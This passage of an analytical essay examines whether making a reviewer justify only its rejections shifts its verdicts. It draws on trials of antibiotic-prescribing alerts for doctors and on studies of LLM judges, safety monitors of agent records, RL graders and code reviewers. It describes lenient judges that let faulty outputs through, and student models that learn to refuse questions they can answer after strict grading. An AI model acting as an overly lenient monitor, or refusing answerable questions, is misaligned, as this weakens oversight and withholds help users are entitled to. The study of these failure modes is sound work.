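Research on doctors has the comparison group that the patent study lacked. In the 2010s, US physicians and behavioural scientists randomly chose which doctors would get an alert prompting them to justify prescribing an antibiotic, but not to justify leaving one out.

Doctors were asked to justify antibiotic prescriptions in order to reduce overuse. Viruses cause most acute respiratory infections, and antibiotics don't work on viruses. Yet Persell, Friedberg and colleagues (2013), in *Use of behavioral economics and social psychology to improve treatment*, attribute 44% of US outpatient antibiotic prescriptions to these infections. They suspected that many doctors already knew the guidelines and prescribed antibiotics anyway, in which case more education would do little.

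### How the alert worked

The alert appeared in the software doctors use to keep records and order drugs, when a doctor ordered an antibiotic for a diagnosis that doesn't call for one, such as a cold, acute bronchitis or flu. It summarised the guideline, then asked a doctor who still wanted to prescribe to tick a box and type a reason, with no ready-made reasons to choose from. The reason went into the patient's record, where other clinicians could read it. If the doctor typed nothing, the software inserted the sentence "No justification for prescribing antibiotics was given". A doctor who cancelled the order didn't have to give a reason, and the software added nothing to the record. The designers called this an accountable justification.

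A doctor deciding whether to prescribe an antibiotic faces a choice similar in form to a monitor's, though the doctor isn't checking someone else's work. Prescribing corresponds to rejecting, because both are judgments that something is wrong and needs action. A needless prescription therefore corresponds to a false rejection, and sending home a patient who needed an antibiotic corresponds to a false approval. One could instead see a prescription as approving a patient's request. On either view, if having to give reasons discourages a verdict, doctors who must justify prescriptions should prescribe less often.

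### The pilot and the larger trial

Persell, Doctor and colleagues (2016), in *Behavioral interventions to reduce inappropriate antibiotic prescribing*, first tried the alert for a year at one large clinic in Chicago. Twenty-seven physicians and a nurse practitioner took part, and half of them got the alert. It had no detectable effect on needless prescriptions, meaning those for diagnoses that don't call for antibiotics. The odds of a needless prescription were 0.98 times as high with the alert as without it (95% confidence interval 0.42 to 2.29), so the true effect could have been anything from more than halving the odds to more than doubling them.

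The pilot had little chance of finding an effect, because needless prescribing fell sharply with or without the alert. Across all 28 clinicians, needless prescriptions fell from 24.7% of the relevant visits to 5.2%, which left only 46 for the year. Among ten doctors at the same clinic who hadn't joined the study, the rate fell from 35.3% to 28.6%. The participants all took a short course on the guidelines, were paid, and knew that researchers were counting their prescriptions. Persell and colleagues suspect that being watched was enough to change the participants' behaviour, which left little room for the rate to fall further.

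Meeker, Linder and colleagues (2016) ran the larger trial, *Effect of Behavioral Interventions on Inappropriate Antibiotic Prescribing Among Primary Care Practices*, with 248 clinicians at 47 practices in Boston and Los Angeles. They randomised whole practices and tested the interventions for 18 months. Besides the justification alert, they included two other interventions, which practices could receive alone or in combination. "Suggested alternatives" showed doctors a list of non-antibiotic treatments. "Peer comparison" sent them regular emails about whether they were among the "top performers" with the lowest rates of needless prescribing.

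The table gives needless prescriptions as a percentage of the relevant visits. The last two columns come from a follow-up described in CIDRAP's *Peer comparison may yield lasting boost in antibiotic stewardship*. The follow-up estimated the rates separately, so its starting figures differ slightly from those at 18 months.

| | Start | 18 months | Fall beyond control, in points (95% CI) | Follow-up: start | Follow-up: a year later |
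|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 24.1 | 13.1 | – | 14.2 | 11.8 |
| Accountable justification | 23.2 | 5.2 | 7.0 (2.9 to 9.1) | 6.1 | 10.2 |
| Suggested alternatives | 22.1 | 6.1 | 5.0 (−0.1 to 7.8) | 7.4 | 8.8 |
| Peer comparison | 19.9 | 3.7 | 5.2 (1.6 to 6.9) | 4.8 | 6.3 |

The control practices also improved by 11 points, perhaps for the same reasons as in the pilot. Practices with the justification alert improved by 18 points, so the alert accounts for about 7 of them. This is good evidence that the alert made doctors less willing to make the decision they had to justify.

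Within a year after the researchers switched the alerts off, the gap between the justification practices and the control practices had shrunk from about 8 points to under 2 and was no longer statistically significant. The gap for peer comparison shrank less, from about 9 points to 5.5. According to CIDRAP, the researchers suggested that doctors may have quickly noticed when the prompts stopped, while the emails may have made careful prescribing part of their professional self-image. The alert seems to have worked mainly by influencing doctors while they were deciding, rather than by teaching them something lasting.

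### Four things in one alert

The alert made prescribing more work than cancelling, exposed the decision to colleagues, reminded the doctor of the guideline, and signalled that not prescribing was the expected choice. In their plan for the trial, Persell and colleagues expected all four effects to help, and thought doctors might also regret a bad outcome more if they had gone out of their way to prescribe. *The effectiveness of behavioral economics-informed interventions on physician behavioral change* (Wang and Groene, 2020) classifies the alert only as a change in effort. Its scheme puts each intervention in a single category, so the label doesn't show that effort was what mattered.

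The effort of writing a reason probably doesn't explain the whole effect. A doctor in a hurry could leave the box empty and still prescribe, but the record would then contain a sentence that hurt the doctor's reputation by making them look careless. Peer comparison required no writing and still reduced needless prescribing by about 5 points. Doctors shown a list of alternatives didn't have to give a reason either, and the estimated effect was similar, though less certain. The three confidence intervals overlap so much that the trial can't show that requiring reasons works better than a reminder or social pressure.

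A later trial by some of the same researchers comes a little closer to separating the effect of demanding reasons from the effect of the reminder. In *Reducing Care Overuse in Older Patients Using Professional Norms and Accountability*, Persell, Petito and colleagues (2024) gave clinicians at 30 of 60 practices alerts about three kinds of overuse: PSA screening for prostate cancer, urine tests without a specific reason, and overly aggressive drug treatment of diabetes. The alerts for both tests prompted the clinician for a justification and inserted "No justification given" if the clinician gave none. The diabetes alert showed only a warning and a recommended target.

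Relative to practices that got education alone, the yearly rate per 100 patients fell by 8.7 for PSA tests, 5.5 for urine tests and 1.4 for diabetes overtreatment. The larger effects therefore came with the demand for reasons. But skipping a test is easier than changing the drugs of someone who already takes them, which could explain the difference just as well. Almost all of the PSA difference also came from a rise of 8.2 in the control practices, since the rate in the practices with alerts barely changed.

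The urine-test result may partly reflect better record-keeping. Persell and colleagues counted a test as lacking a specific reason if the record held no code for a relevant symptom. If a clinician responded to the alert by recording the symptom but still ordered the test, the result would have looked like an improvement. They acknowledge that their data can't always distinguish overtesting from poor documentation. According to HealthDay's *Effect of Behavioral Intervention on Reducing Care Overuse in Seniors Not Sustained* (2025), the effect on urine tests lasted for a year after the alerts ended, while the effect on PSA tests did not. Clinicians might well have kept entering the codes, but a real change in testing habits could also explain the lasting effect.

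Doctors could have evaded the antibiotic alert in a similar way, by choosing a diagnosis that didn't trigger it. The pilot showed no sign of this. Evasion would have lowered the share of respiratory visits with diagnoses that don't call for antibiotics, but that share was 26.0% in the year before the study and 28.7% during it.

The signal that a justification requirement sends may matter more than the reason itself. In a 2018 trial that Wang and Groene summarise, doctors received a list of patients who were eligible for a statin, a cholesterol-lowering drug, and had to choose whether to prescribe it, with a justification required. The researchers wanted more prescribing, and it rose by an estimated 4.1 percentage points, although the confidence interval (−0.8 to 13.1) includes no effect. A justification requirement doesn't always discourage prescribing; its effect depends on which choice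 the doctor has to defend and what the surrounding message recommends.

Two of the four ingredients, the guideline and the signal, could apply fully to a language model because both are text that a prompt can contain. Effort should matter less to a model. A model also has no colleagues who might think less of it, though its training could have made it sensitive to who will read an answer. The instruction "If you reject, explain why" contains no guideline, and it signals the expected verdict much more weakly than an alert that a doctor's choice goes against professional advice. The 7-point effect is therefore a poor guide to how far such an instruction would shift a model's verdicts.

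### Whether patients went without antibiotics they needed

The trial's main outcome covered only visits where the diagnosis didn't call for an antibiotic. It gives the equivalent of the false-rejection rate, but not the share of patients who needed the drug and got it, so d' and c are unknown. Fewer needless prescriptions could mean either better judgment or a general reluctance to prescribe.

Suppose that doctors in the control practices gave antibiotics to 95% of the patients who needed them. With needless prescriptions at 13.1%, their d' would be about 2.8 and their c about −0.3. If the alert changed only the criterion, cutting needless prescriptions to 5.2% would also reduce the share of patients treated among those who needed antibiotics, from 95% to 87%, and raise c to about 0.2. If the alert instead made doctors better at telling which patients needed antibiotics, the trial's headline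 result would be the same, but doctors could still treat 95% of those patients, with a d' of about 3.3 and a c close to 0.

The researchers looked for harm by tracking return visits. In the pilot, a physician who didn't know which interventions each clinician had received reviewed the cases of patients who went home without an antibiotic and returned within 30 days with a bacterial respiratory infection. In eight cases, about 0.3%, an antibiotic at the first visit might have helped. None of the eight patients died or had a prolonged hospital stay, and the cases were spread evenly across the groups. In the larger trial, return visits for possible bacterial infections were about as common with most combinations of interventions as in the control practices. But the rate was about 1.4% in practices that had both the justification alert and peer comparison, compared with 0.4% in the control practices.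 The absolute risk is small, but the increase is what one would expect if the combined pressure made some doctors too reluctant to prescribe.

Evidence from related interventions is mostly reassuring. Alshehri, Alshaiban and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Effects of Antimicrobial Stewardship Interventions on Pediatric Antibiotic Prescribing*, reviewed eight trials in children and found no increase in repeat consultations or hospital admissions in the trials that reported them, though none tested the justification alert. In the 2024 trial of older patients, emergency care for urinary infections didn't rise, but poorly controlled diabetes became slightly more common, by about 0.5 per 100, among patients whose treatment had been too aggressive. The diabetes alert didn't ask for reasons, so a warning alone may cause some overcorrection.

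The antibiotic alert also targeted cases where prescribing was usually wrong. It didn't appear for patients with conditions such as heart failure or chronic lung disease, to whom the guidelines might not apply. A higher threshold for prescribing does little harm among patients who rarely need the drug. A rule that makes an AI monitor justify only its rejections normally isn't targeted this way. The monitor must give reasons whether a rejection would stop a dangerous action or block harmless work.

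### When having to give reasons improves judgment

Lerner and Tetlock's *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999) reviews psychological research on how people decide when they expect to answer for their decisions. It concludes that accountability improves thinking only under fairly narrow conditions. People think most carefully and self-critically if they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to explain themselves to someone whose view they don't know. It also helps if that person is well informed, has a legitimate reason to ask, and cares about accuracy and about how the decision was made. Their later review, *Bridging Individual, Interpersonal, and Institutional Approaches to Judgment and Decision Making* (2003), examines when accountability affects cognitive bias.

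People who know what their audience wants to hear tend to move towards that position. Psych Safety's *Accountability*, a summary of a 1985 essay by Tetlock, explains the underlying assumption that people generally want to keep the approval of those they answer to. People who have already committed to a decision tend to look for arguments that defend it. In the experiment in *Do the Right Thing*, advertising agency staff took part in a simulated meeting about an advertisement, and accountability sometimes led them to emphasise information that their constituencies would find acceptable over the most accurate information. Hall (2015) lists further harms that researchers have linked to accountability, including more age stereotyping and flawed performance evaluations.

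By these standards, the antibiotic alert was better suited to shifting doctors' decisions than to helping them tell which patients needed antibiotics. It showed doctors the guideline's recommendation before requesting a justification that colleagues would read, and those colleagues presumably agreed with the guideline. It also appeared after the doctor had chosen the drug, although doctors had learned about the alert in training. Needless prescribing fell because the guideline was right about most of these patients. The same pressure to follow a mistaken guideline would presumably have made prescribing worse.

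A developer could use a monitor's prompt to recreate the more favourable conditions. The developer could tell the monitor that someone will check its reasoning whether it approves or rejects, avoid hinting at a preferred verdict, and ask for the reasons before the verdict. But these conditions come from research on people, and a model may not respond as a person would to being told that someone will check its reasoning.

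## LLM judges that approve too readily, and models trained on their verdicts

A language model may lean towards one verdict even without a prompt that makes it explain only its rejections. When researchers tested LLM judges with prompts that asked for reasons with both verdicts or with neither, most of the judges leaned towards approval. Exceptions include Chen and colleagues' restaurant judges and some judges of code, so the lean depends on the task as well as the model.

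### Fourteen judges of programming feedback

In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) started with 366 faulty Python programs written by high-school students. Language models corrected each program and wrote comments telling the student what to fix. Human experts then marked every comment from six of the models as valid or invalid. About 7.5% of these comments were invalid, meaning they gave wrong advice or referred to code that wasn't in the student's program.

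Fourteen models then judged the comments. Most approved over 96% of the valid comments but caught under 25% of the invalid ones. A judge with exactly those rates has a d' of about 1.1 and a c of 1.2, twice the c of the more lenient judge in Collot and colleagues' comparison. It rejects invalid comments about six times as often as valid ones, so its rare rejections are informative. AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations*, a summary by the university group behind the study, is therefore a little unfair in describing such a judge as "essentially rubber-stamping everything", which would mean a d' of 0.

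The strictest judge, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, caught 53.5% of the invalid comments but approved only 83.8% of the valid ones. Its d' is also about 1.1 and its c is 0.4, so it was stricter than a typical judge but no better at telling valid comments from invalid ones.

Whether the other judges were too lenient depends on how harmful each kind of error is, which Jain and colleagues didn't measure. By the threshold formula, the typical judge's criterion is correct if a false approval is about 3.3 times as harmful as a false rejection, and Gemini's is correct if it is about 7.6 times as harmful. At the nine-to-one ratio of the billing example, a judge with this sensitivity should catch about 60% of invalid comments, even though that means rejecting 20% of valid ones, so the typical judge would have a clear approval bias.

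A reject-only rule can't explain the leniency, because the prompt made the judges write an analysis of every comment before classifying it. Other features of the prompt may have contributed. The prompt attributed the comments to a teaching assistant, whom a model might be reluctant to contradict, and its worked example opened with a valid comment. The study didn't vary these features, so their effect is unknown.

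### An earlier measure of leniency

Researchers had noticed the same tendency in older models. Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024), in *Judging the Judges*, had models mark trivia answers "correct" or "incorrect", with the right answers in front of them and no reasons required. They summarised each judge with two numbers. The judge gives the right verdict with probability P_c, and otherwise says "correct" with probability P+, which they call the leniency bias. It follows that

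false-approval rate = (1 − P_c) × P+

false-rejection rate = (1 − P_c) × (1 − P+)

P+ is therefore the false-approval rate divided by the sum of the two error rates, so a value above 0.5 means that the judge errs towards approval. Thakur and colleagues list P+ for eight judges, and seven were above 0.5. The table converts the results for four of the eight into the measures used for other monitors.

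| Judge | P_c | P+ | Wrong answers approved | Right answers rejected | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.87 | 0.69 | 9% | 4% | 3.1 | 0.2 |
| Llama-3 70B | 0.87 | 0.90 | 12% | 1% | 3.4 | 0.5 |
| Llama-2 70B | 0.66 | 0.99 | 34% | 0.3% | 3.1 | 1.1 |
| JudgeLM 7B | 0.68 | 0.19 | 6% | 26% | 2.2 | −0.5 |

The conversion suggests that Llama-2 70B was about as sensitive as GPT-4 Turbo but more lenient, even though its P_c makes it look like a much worse judge. Its d' is imprecise, however, because its false-rejection rate was only 0.3%.

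All four judges were far more sensitive than those in the Singapore study, presumably because they could compare each answer with a reference. With a d' of 3.1 and the same c of 1.2, the typical judge of programming comments would have caught about 63% of the invalid ones instead of 25%, so its low catch rate comes from poor sensitivity as well as leniency. Reference answers didn't help equally with every fault. GPT-4 Turbo caught 98% of the answers that named the wrong person or thing, but only 34% of the incomplete ones.

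### Voting and statistical correction

Jain and colleagues first tried to correct the leniency by combining the 14 judges. A majority vote caught only 19.2% of the invalid comments, since most judges approved most of them. A "minority veto", which rejects a comment if at least four judges do, caught 30.9% and still approved 95.5% of the valid ones. These rates give a d' of 1.2 and a c of 1.1, barely different from a single judge's.

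More votes can't help much when the judges miss the same faults. Over a quarter of the invalid comments got past all 14 judges. A rule that let any single judge veto a comment would still accept those invalid comments, and could reject up to 42% of the valid ones.

The veto worked much better for the researchers' purpose, which was to estimate what share of a new model's comments are valid. The worst individual judge misjudged that share by 17.6 percentage points for one of the six models. The largest error with a majority vote was 14.8 points, or 4.8 after the researchers repaired many of the judges' malformed replies. With the veto it was 2.8 points, because the veto's mistakes nearly cancel. Out of 1,000 comments, 925 of them valid, it wrongly rejects about 42 and wrongly approves about 52, so it estimates the valid share at 93.5% instead of 92.5%.

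The researchers' second method corrects for the bias directly. If g is the true share of valid comments, the share that a judge approves is

P = g × (share of valid comments approved) + (1 − g) × (share of invalid comments approved)

Someone who knows the judge's two approval rates can solve this for g. The typical judge approves 96% of valid comments and 75% of invalid ones, so if it approves 94% of a new model's comments, g is (0.94 − 0.75) / (0.96 − 0.75), or about 90%. If it approves 95%, g is about 95%. A one-point change in the approval rate changes the estimate by nearly five points, so a single lenient judge gives an imprecise estimate even when its bias is known exactly.

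Jain and colleagues therefore fitted the equation to all 14 judges and all 14 comment-writing models at once, using the human labels to anchor the estimates. Without any labels, the largest error was 15.8 points, worse than the majority vote. Labels for one model's comments made the method as accurate as the best vote, and labels for five models reduced the average error on the sixth to 1.2 points. The method assumes that a judge's approval rates are the same whichever model wrote the comments. That won't be true if a new model makes subtler mistakes.

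The correction changes the estimated total but not the individual verdicts. A company can use it to estimate that 8% of a model's comments are wrong, but not to identify which ones. That is enough to choose between two models, but it doesn't help a monitor decide whether to block a particular action.

### Whether stating a standard moves the threshold

A developer who finds a judge too lenient might tell it to be stricter. Two studies from 2026 seem to disagree about whether this works.

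*Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (Weng, Feng and Xie, 2026) gave LLM judges a written safety policy and records of what AI agents had done, and asked whether each agent had behaved safely. Each judge saw the same 200 records under a strict policy and a lenient one, and gave a short rationale with either verdict. The table shows how many verdicts changed. "Clear-cut" records are those that human annotators labelled the same way under a strict standard and a lenient one. The last column comes from a separate test that only softened the wording of obligations, for example from "must not" to "should avoid". It subtracts the changes that occur when a judge sees the same prompt again.

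| Judge | Strict to lenient policy, all records | Strict to lenient policy, clear-cut records | Softer obligations only, beyond chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 70.5% | 68.0% | −2.5% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 61.5% | 58.7% | 1.0% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 59.0% | – | 1.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 35.0% | 30.0% | 6.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 32.0% | 31.3% | 4.9% |

When the policy went from strict to lenient, 516 verdicts changed, all but one from "unsafe" to "safe". The lenient policy must have raised c for every judge, because it removed rejections and added at most one. Its effect on d' is unknown, since the counts don't separate truly unsafe records from safe ones.

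The changed verdicts on clear-cut records are harder to defend. The human label was the same under both standards, so a judge that changed its verdict gave one that didn't match the label under one of them. Either the judges overreacted to the change in policy, or the two policies differed more than the annotators' two standards did.

In the other study, *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (Yue and Vance, 2026), a judge decided whether trivia answers were correct, replying only "Yes" or "No". With the ordinary prompt, it accepted 70% of one model's answers and 80% of another's. Telling it to say Yes only if the answer "is fully correct and you are certain of it" had a much smaller effect than someone asking for certainty would expect. It still accepted 68% and 76%, and the share of the first model's correct answers that it rejected rose from 8.9% to 10.4%.

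The two experiments changed different things. Weng and colleagues changed the standard of proof, but also the rule for doubtful cases and the definition of a violation. Under the strict policy, judges had to choose "unsafe" when in doubt and count any sharing of user data as unsafe unless the user had authorised that exact recipient. Under the lenient policy, they were to lean towards "safe" in borderline cases, and a violation required clear evidence that the user hadn't authorised the recipient, or significant harm. An agent that shared data without explicit permission could therefore break the strict policy but comply with the lenient one, even if the judge was certain of every fact. Instructions can't redefine a correct trivia answer in this way. Softening the obligations alone had only a small effect, which also suggests that most of the shift came from the other changes to the policy.

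Weng and colleagues also used a wider contrast, comparing a strict policy with a lenient one, while Yue and Vance compared a strict prompt with a neutral one. The trivia judge was also a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, and was probably already close to certain about most of the answers it accepted. To make it accept only 35% of answers, Yue and Vance had to ignore its Yes or No and require it to give "Yes" a probability of over 97%. A model that is already nearly certain can follow an instruction to approve only when certain and hardly change its verdicts.

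Developers should tell the judge what counts as a fault and what to do when in doubt, or set a numerical cutoff if the judge's probabilities are available. Asking for more certainty may have little effect.

Irrelevant text can also change verdicts, which matters when testing a line such as "If you reject, explain why". Weng and colleagues added a version number and review notes to the policy without changing what it required. Between 2.5% and 10.5% of verdicts changed, mostly from "safe" to "unsafe". GPT-5.4-mini had the highest figure, but nearly 7% of its verdicts changed even when the same prompt was repeated. An experiment on the "explain why" line should therefore compare it with an irrelevant line of the same length and run each prompt several times.

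### Training on a judge's verdicts

Leniency matters more when a judge's verdicts train another model. In reinforcement learning, a model tries answers and a grader rewards some of them, which makes similar answers more likely. Yue and Vance ran 814 such training runs on two small student models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. A student earned 1 point for an answer the grader accepted, 0 for one it rejected, and half a point for "I don't know". With a perfect grader, a student should answer whenever it is more likely than not to be right.

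On questions about well-known people and places, four judges at their default thresholds accepted 62% to 87% of the students' answers, including 18% to 55% of the wrong ones. Their values of c ranged from about 0 to 0.8. Yue and Vance then made each judge stricter by raising its cutoff, the probability of correctness it had to assign to an answer before rewarding it. The table shows results for one judge, Qwen3.5-9B, used to train Llama. The first three columns after the cutoff describe the judge, and the last three describe the trained student on new questions.

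| Cutoff | Wrong answers rewarded | Right answers rejected | c | "I don't know" | Wrong answers | Known capitals of former states refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 49% | 13% | 0.6 | 1% | 18% | 0% |
| 0.80 | 18% | 26% | −0.1 | 26% | 6% | 42% |
| 0.94 | 6% | 42% | −0.7 | 48% | 2% | 88% |
| 0.98 | 2% | 56% | −1.1 | 61% | under 1% | 98% |
| Answer key instead of a judge | – | – | – | 10% | 11% | 2% |

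The effect on "I don't know" follows from the rewards. If the student has a probability p of being right, an answer at the default cutoff earns 0.87p + 0.49(1 − p) on average. That beats the half point for abstaining once p exceeds about 3%, so the student has almost no incentive to abstain. At the strictest cutoff, an answer earns 0.44p + 0.02(1 − p), which is always less than half a point. The student should therefore always abstain if the judge's errors are spread evenly across questions. They aren't, so the student learns which kinds of question are still worth answering.

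### What the student keeps from a lenient judge

A student also memorises wrong answers that its judge rewarded, but this mostly affects the questions it trained on. On those questions, a judge rewarded its own student's wrong answers 34 percentage points more often than other judges did. On new questions the gap was only 3 points. Yue and Vance confirmed this with an artificial grader that rewarded an arbitrary 35% of wrong answers, with no pattern connecting them. After training, the grader rewarded about 84% of its student's wrong answers on the training questions and about 35% on new ones, the rate expected by chance.

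Lenient verdicts affect a student model's answers to new questions when the leniency follows a pattern the student can detect. Students trained with a grader that rewarded long answers, including wrong ones, gave long answers to new questions in all eight runs. Training with a code reviewer that is lenient towards confident comments or familiar-looking code might lead to a similar habit, though the study covered only short trivia answers.

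More generally, the student model never learns to abstain. Llama trained with the judge at its default cutoff gave 18 wrong answers per 100 new questions, compared with 11 when trained with an answer key. On a harder set of 2,569 questions, mostly about obscure subjects, both models scored lower after training with the default judge than before. Qwen fell from 40 points to 34, and Llama from 33 to 31.

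A more knowledgeable grader prevents most of this harm, but the students gain little of its knowledge. Yue and Vance compared the students with untrained models that answered each question 32 times and abstained where their answers disagreed most. Students trained with an answer key, or with a much stronger model as judge, were no better than these untrained models at choosing which questions to answer. The grader's knowledge corrected about one extra answer in a hundred.

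### What the student keeps from a strict judge

Before training, Llama knew the capitals of 187 states that no longer exist, such as the Roman Empire and Yugoslavia. After training at the strictest cutoff, it answered "I don't know" for 98% of them, on questions it had never seen in training. It still named nearly all the capitals of present-day countries. When Yue and Vance blocked the words "I don't know", Llama gave the right capital for 94% of the states it had refused, so it had kept the knowledge but stopped using it.

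Only a few verdicts caused this. Of the 750 training questions, 17 asked about former states. Llama answered 12 of those correctly, but the judge rejected 11 of its correct answers. For example, it rejected "Rome" as the capital of the Roman Republic because it gave that answer a 96% chance of being correct, and the cutoff was 98%.

To show that these verdicts were the cause, Yue and Vance copied the judge's verdicts at the 0.80 cutoff and changed only those 12 by hand. Students refused to answer 5% of the questions about capitals when the grader accepted all 12 answers, and 90% when it rejected them all. Both groups said "I don't know" to under a tenth of new questions overall, so someone monitoring only the overall abstention rate would have missed the difference.

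False rejections spread further than false approvals because they depend more on the question. A judge that rejects one right answer to a question tends to reject other right answers to it, and to related questions. The student sees the question, so it can learn to avoid answering that kind of question. A false approval depends more on the particular wrong answer, which is unlikely to come up again. Students also exaggerated the pattern, with Llama refusing 62% to 95% of the former-state capitals that its own judge would have accepted.

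Combining judges didn't fix the problem, for much the same reason that majority voting failed in the Singapore study. A majority of five judges, set to the same strictness, still led students to refuse 85% (Qwen) and 95% (Llama) of the capitals they knew. A moderate cutoff didn't avoid the problem either. At 0.80, Llama scored almost as well as at 0.50 and made a third as many mistakes, so a developer might well choose that setting. But it already refused 42% of the capitals.

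An answer key that rejects right answers can do similar damage. For one set of questions, the key listed so few acceptable phrasings that it rejected over a third of the answers that a more careful check counted as right. The rejections affected all kinds of questions, and in four of six runs Qwen learned to answer "I don't know" to everything.

### Teaching abstention without a stricter judge

Yue and Vance left the judge at its default cutoff and raised the reward for "I don't know" from 0.5 to 0.85. Llama then refused only 1% of the former-state capitals, but it abstained on 5% of new questions and answered 26% of them wrongly. With an answer key in place of the judge and the same reward, it abstained on 15% and answered 16% wrongly. The larger reward therefore kept Llama from refusing the former-state capitals as a category, but it did not make up for the judge's leniency.

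Removing the judge worked better. Before training, Yue and Vance had the student answer each question 32 times. If at least 20 of the answers agreed, training rewarded that answer. Otherwise, it rewarded only "I don't know". Students trained this way scored, on average, within 0.2 points of those trained with an answer key, and they refused only about a tenth of the capitals. The method did worse for Qwen on one set of questions, where answers that at least 20 samples agreed on were often wrong. It also suits only tasks in which many attempts can be compared, so it wouldn't easily replace a monitor that reviews a long code change.

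None of these judges had to give reasons, so the study can't show how a reject-only rule would affect training, but it does suggest a case where one might help. At the strictest cutoff, the judge rejected many answers that it considered probably correct, and it would have struggled to name a fault in them. When Yue and Vance put one set of questions to the Qwen judge directly, it gave the right answer to 81% of those where it had rejected one student's right answer, and 67% for the other student. A judge that had to supply the correct answer with every rejection might therefore avoid many of these mistaken rejections. It might also invent faults to justify them, and the student would then learn to avoid the same questions as before.

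## Code reviewers asked to explain only a rejection

In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) had five language models review short programs under three prompts. One prompt required reasons for a rejection but not for an approval, and most of the models became stricter under it. This is the closest thing to a direct test of a reject-only rule, but the prompt also asked for a corrected program after each rejection. The request for a fix, rather than the demand for reasons, may have caused the extra strictness.

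### Three prompts

The programs came from HumanEval, MBPP and QuixBugs, three public collections of small programming tasks. Each task describes in English what a Python function should do. Jin and Chen paired every description with a correct function and a faulty one, which gave them over 700 tasks and 1,400 programs. A model saw one program at a time, couldn't run it, and had to say whether it met the description. The prompts differed in what had to follow the verdict:

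- Verdict only: answer YES or NO.
- Reasons either way: answer YES or NO, then briefly explain why the code does or doesn't meet the requirement.
- Full: answer YES or NO. If the answer is NO, explain what is wrong, referring to particular lines or behaviours, and then write a corrected program.

The table gives the percentage of correct programs each model rejected and the percentage of faulty ones it approved. Jin and Chen report two sets of results for Full. The table uses the main set, except for GPT-4o's false approvals, which come from the other.

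| Model | Tasks | False rejections: verdict only | Reasons either way | Full | False approvals: verdict only | Reasons either way | Full |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | HumanEval | 26.2 | 58.5 | 73.2 | 2.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| | MBPP | 35.9 | 74.1 | 87.9 | 3.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| | QuixBugs | 35.0 | 45.0 | 60.0 | 10.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | HumanEval | 25.6 | 23.2 | 34.1 | 8.5 | 7.3 | 5.5 |
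| | MBPP | 34.7 | 35.1 | 39.6 | 10.3 | 11.1 | 7.7 |
| | QuixBugs | 25.0 | 22.5 | 32.5 | 22.5 | 22.5 | 17.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | HumanEval | 26.2 | 34.1 | 36.0 | 2.4 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| | MBPP | 58.5 | 55.7 | 62.3 | 6.6 | 6.9 | 5.4 |
| | QuixBugs | 40.0 | 40.0 | 50.0 | 5.0 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | HumanEval | 35.9 | 31.1 | 48.8 | 6.7 | 14.6 | 4.9 |
| | MBPP | 60.9 | 47.8 | 74.3 | 5.3 | 7.1 | 4.3 |
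| | QuixBugs | 40.0 | 32.5 | 62.5 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 27.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | HumanEval | 57.3 | 86.6 | 84.1 | 17.1 | 6.7 | 6.1 |
| | MBPP | 74.7 | 91.9 | 88.2 | 3.6 | 0.4 | 1.9 |
| | QuixBugs | 52.5 | 87.5 | 77.5 | 27.5 | 5.0 | 30.0 |

The most useful comparison is between "reasons either way" and Full, because a model had to explain its rejections under both but its approvals only under "reasons either way". False rejections rose on all three sets of tasks for four of the five models and fell on all three for Llama, which had been rejecting about nine in ten correct programs.

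If the effort of writing discourages rejections, reviewers should be more lenient under Full, which dropped the explanation for approvals and added a whole corrected program to every rejection. Only Llama became more lenient, so the effort of writing can't have been the main influence on the other four models.

Asking for reasons with both verdicts had no consistent effect compared with asking for none. It raised GPT-4o's false rejections on HumanEval by 32 points, and Full added a further 15, but it lowered Mistral's false rejections on every set of tasks. A developer who compared only "verdict only" with Full would therefore have attributed much of GPT-4o's increase to the reject-only rule, when it came from asking for any explanation at all.

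### Stricter, but no better at finding faults

MBPP has the most tasks, so its rates give the most stable estimates of d' and c. The table leaves out GPT-4o because it caught every faulty MBPP program under two of the prompts, so its d' would depend on the correction for rates of 100%.

| Model | Verdict only: d' | c | Reasons either way: d' | c | Full: d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 1.66 | −0.44 | 1.60 | −0.42 | 1.69 | −0.58 |
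| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.29 | −0.86 | 1.34 | −0.81 | 1.29 | −0.96 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 1.34 | −0.95 | 1.52 | −0.71 | 1.06 | −1.18 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.14 | −1.23 | 1.27 | −2.03 | 0.89 | −1.63 |

Gemini and Claude had a slightly stricter criterion under Full than with reasons either way, and their sensitivity stayed about the same. Mistral became much stricter and also less sensitive. Its lower d' might partly reflect bell curves of unequal width, but the raw rates also support a drop in sensitivity. With reasons either way, Mistral approved correct programs 7.3 times as often as faulty ones. Under Full, it approved far fewer programs of either kind and the ratio fell to 6.0, so its approval was slightly weaker evidence that a program worked.

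GPT-4o's added strictness on HumanEval brought even less benefit. It already caught all 164 faulty programs when it had to give reasons for either verdict, so Full only led it to reject another 24 correct programs.

Every c in the table is negative, even when no reasons were required, so these reviewers were biased toward rejection, unlike most of the judges of programming comments and trivia. In the billing example, where a false approval does nine times as much harm as a false rejection and the base rate is 10%, the best c is 0. At that base rate, switching Mistral from reasons either way to Full would catch about 3 more faults per 1,000 programs and reject about 240 more correct ones. The switch would be worthwhile only if a false approval did about 85 times as much harm as a false rejection.

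### How firm the result is

Some of the changes are small. Claude's rise on HumanEval is a difference of three programs, and QuixBugs has 40 tasks, so each program there accounts for 2.5 percentage points.

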